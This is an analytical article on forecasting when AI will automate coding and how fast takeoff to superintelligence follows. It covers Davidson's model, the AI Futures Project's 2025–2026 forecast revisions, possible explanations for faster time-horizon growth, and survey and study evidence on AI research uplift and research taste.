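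The reviewer also doubts the model's equations. Davidson multiplies software efficiency by physical compute, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cites 2021 experiments by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs, an older network design. Extrapolating from their results, the reviewer calculates that a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP would understate the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers at 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 150. Three breakthroughs of that kind would increase the error to a factor of several million.

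If this is right, software progress has a larger effect as training runs grow, so AI would arrive earlier and takeoff would probably be shorter. The Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but not the equations, so its range of results doesn't include this possibility.

Uncertainty about which model is right can correlate early arrival with fast takeoff, even if the two are uncorrelated within each model. The reviewer sees a good chance that new algorithmic tricks will make AI arrive much sooner, and take off much faster, than Davidson's model predicts. If that doesn't happen and a model like Davidson's is correct, the reviewer expects a wider gap, and therefore a slower takeoff than Davidson's model predicts.

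A forecaster can also expect an earlier arrival with a slower takeoff. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's update of early 2026, one reader reported forecasts close to Lifland's for both milestones, but put AC earlier and TED-AI later, which makes the takeoff longer. Some simulation runs show the same pattern, because the correlation is imperfect. The combination makes sense if coding is easy to automate but research taste improves slowly, or if a shortage of compute for experiments limits research once AI writes all the code.

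## If AI progress speeds up, should takeoff forecasts change too?

Takeoff forecasts should change only if the cause of the speed-up will still be acting during takeoff. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and almost any explanation for this implies an earlier arrival date, but only some also imply a shorter takeoff.

Four explanations are plausible:

- Developers got a one-off boost from scaling up *reinforcement learning*, in which AI attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.
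- Automating coding takes less effective compute than forecasters expected.
- Horizon growth is superexponential, so each doubling is easier than the last.
- AI already speeds up the research that improves it, and this feedback is getting stronger.

The next table is an invented example. Horizons used to double every seven months and now double every four, so progress is 75% faster. At the old pace, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in four years and superintelligence (ASI) three years later. In the last two rows, the pace also rises by 25% a year.

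| Explanation | Years until the AC | Years from the AC to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None (the old pace returns at once) | 4 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the boost lasting one more year | 3.3 | 3 |
| Automating coding takes less compute | 2.3 | 3 |
| Coding and all later steps take less compute | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Superexponential horizons | 1.8 | 3 |
| Growing feedback from automated research | 1.8 | 1 |

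The last two rows give the same arrival date, but takeoff is three times as long with superexponential horizons as with growing feedback, because horizons stop mattering once AI has automated coding, while the feedback continues. A lower compute requirement has two rows because the later steps may not take little compute even if automating coding does. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that they will.

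The boost from reinforcement learning has to end because developers can't keep raising its share of training compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, it takes up 57% after three years and can't grow much faster than the total from then on. The boost could still bring the date forward a long way if AI reached the milestone before the boost ended. Lifland told AXRP that in 2024 his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers had done little training on long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude might be enough.

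### Telling the explanations apart

Horizon data alone can't separate these explanations, but each one predicts something about another measurement.

| Explanation | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Its share of training compute | Fast progress continues after it takes up most of the compute |
| Lower requirement | Effective compute per horizon doubling | Each doubling takes as much as before 2024 |
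| Superexponential horizons | Benchmarks that don't compare AI with people | Those benchmarks speed up just as much |
| Feedback from automated research | Coding uplift, research taste, and software efficiency relative to staff and experiment compute | Extra staff and compute fully explain the software gains |

Kokotajlo leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation for the faster growth in METR's horizons in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. Other benchmarks, which nobody expects to be superexponential, had sped up too, and developers had begun scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, when the trend changed. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the faster trend was the upturn expected a year or two before horizons become unbounded.

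His explanation implied that progress should slow towards its long-run rate "starting about now". But the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update reports that the fast trend continued over the next few months with Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than he thought. Developers could help settle this by publishing how they divide their training compute.

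Feedback from automated research is a poor explanation for a change that began in 2024, because AI was doing little of the research then. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025. Research taste also sped up too late to explain the change. Jaffe and Sherburn found a break in the trend of their compute multiplier in December 2025, more than a year after horizons began growing faster. Feedback could still account for some of the progress in 2026.

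Software efficiency is hard to interpret because it depends on a capability benchmark. It measures how much less compute an AI needs to reach the same score. Better reinforcement learning raises it, and so does AI speeding up AI research. To detect this feedback, a forecaster also has to know how fast research staff and experiment compute grew, and check whether software improved faster than those inputs can explain. Compute growth is easier to measure, but forecasters can't use it to work out how much compute a milestone requires.

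Misjudging the cause can also lead a forecaster to count the same acceleration twice. Suppose horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, 0.2 of which come from AI's help with research. Each doubling then takes 0.4 OOMs. A forecaster who overlooks AI's help would count only one OOM of growth and conclude that each doubling takes 0.33. If the forecaster then simulates the future with AI's help included, horizons double 3.6 times a year instead of three. The AI Futures Project's code had an error of this kind until August 2026.

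### How much AI speeds up research so far

Developers report that AI now does much of their coding and a growing share of their research. At Anthropic, AI was writing more than 80% of approved code by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic or OpenAI. But in August 2026, AI completed only 26% of research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI found that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

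These percentages don't show how much faster research has become. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated their own speedup from AI. The typical answer rose from 1.25-fold with a model released in September 2025 to fourfold with one used internally from the following February. Taken at face value, these answers imply that the speedup minus one doubled every two months. The project lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo uses five months.

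The surveys are weak evidence for the level of uplift. The first covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would affect the growth rate less, but the two surveys also summarised answers differently, one with a median and the other with a geometric mean. By comparison, METR's study found speedups of at most 1.2-fold, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7-fold for all AI research labour, not just coding.

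How much these speedups accelerate AI progress depends on whether experiments or labour limit research. The next table gives a rough calculation using Thomas Kwa's 2026 growth rates, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute. It treats each figure as a speedup of *all* research labour, which is a generous reading of the survey. One column uses the middle of Kwa's ranges, where labour's exponent is about 0.21. The other uses 0.78, which assumes that the exponents of labour and compute add up to one and that compute's is 0.22, as the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* implied.

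| Speedup of research labour | Extra growth in effective compute if experiments are the main limit | Extra growth if labour is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1% | 5% |
| 1.7-fold | 7% | 27% |
| 4-fold | 19% | 71% |

Only the bottom right cell comes close to the 75% speedup in the invented example, and it combines the highest uplift with the weakest limit from experiments. Even that combination would explain only progress in 2026. In the table, the same fourfold speedup could mean weak or strong feedback, so measuring coding uplift more accurately wouldn't settle the question.

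Other evidence so far also suggests the feedback is modest. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it was below the level needed for self-sustaining progress, and Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains haven't reached that threshold but are probably approaching it. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of events with its *AI 2027* scenario, AI's speedup of software research has progressed much more slowly, relative to the scenario, than most of the other things it predicted. Some of that shortfall arises because the project has since lowered its estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start.

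Rising uplift doesn't prove that AI is close to working alone. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's August post, one commenter called uplift a reasonable proxy because AI will continuously take on more of the work until it can do all of it. A reader objected that a programmer handing AI a well-planned component is different from a manager asking it for a whole system. Another reader trusted revenue least as a measure of progress, because sales can grow through pilot projects and financing deals while capability stands still.

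To reduce the uncertainty about feedback, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments, and to running AI that does research. Companies would also report the share of research contributions that comes from AI.

### What changed the forecasts

Forecasts have moved in both directions since 2023, and the date and takeoff duration haven't always moved together.

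| Revision | Arrival date | Takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model with newer data | From about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s | Shorter, by the simple formula | Evidence of faster growth in compute and algorithms |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model | Slower | Modelling |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo | New horizon data and judgements about new models |
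| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower | Modelling, in the case of takeoff |

The AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the Full Takeoff Model's date under Davidson's own settings (the median across his random draws was 2043). The project reports only new dates for its rerun, but faster growth in effective compute should shorten takeoff too. Without any help from AI, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute takes 7.2 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth Davidson expected, and 3.9 years at the 10.7-fold growth that followed. The 3.9-year figure assumes that the fast growth lasts through takeoff.

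Little of the December 2025 revision came from new evidence. It delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by five years, about four of which came from changes to the modelling and to the projections of compute and staff. Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted, and that figure depended on using horizons at 80% reliability, since Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50%. The takeoff forecast became slower mainly because the project had changed how it estimated the feedback from research taste.

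The forecasters' personal views followed a similar path. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. By January 2026 their medians were later again, at December 2030 and January 2035, although horizons were still growing quickly.

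In 2022 Lifland moved his median forecast earlier because AI had beaten his expectations on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks. In mid-2024 he moved it earlier again, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. In July 2025 he moved it later because of corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A history of medians therefore reflects evidence, modelling and the influence of colleagues, and a forecaster who treats every revision as news about AI will overreact.

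The *Guardian* and some other newspapers exaggerated the latest change by comparing the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new model's median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its most likely year, so the two would have differed even if the forecast had not changed.

In April 2026, new horizon data moved forecasts of the AC earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that the medians for TED-AI moved by a similar amount, about 1.5 years, so the interval between the two milestones hardly changed. The main changes were to the doubling time and the horizon an AC needs, which affect takeoff only by changing when it starts. Kokotajlo also made small changes to his takeoff parameters, which made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

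Part of the April shift came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time.

The latest update, in August 2026, moved the two forecasts in opposite directions. Dates became slightly earlier, partly because the AI Futures Project had added coding uplift and revenue as ways to forecast the AC. The model's takeoff became somewhat slower because the project began simulating training runs. However, early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's organisation led Lifland to raise his median rate of improvement in research taste by about a tenth, which pushes towards a faster takeoff.

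Kokotajlo also compared the pace of actual events with the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method doesn't rely on a theory of why progress is fast or slow, so it is useful for forecasting dates but uninformative about takeoff. A slow start could mean that the whole scenario will take longer, or only that the feedback hasn't begun.

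In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values. Jaffe and Sherburn's study of research taste appeared ten months later. When they put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, the median ASI date moved earlier. Such evidence should change a takeoff forecast, because research taste drives the later stages of the model.

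How much the result should change the forecast depends on whether it carries over to real AI development. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each researcher a single chip and one experiment at a time, while AI companies run many large experiments in parallel. They assume that taste improves equally fast in both settings. They also tested how well models predict the results of experiments, and found that the errors have fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, by about 0.05 a year. For comparison, simply repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap to the lowest achievable error by about October 2030. A forecaster who relies on the compute multiplier would shorten takeoff sharply, but the prediction test gives much less reason to do so.
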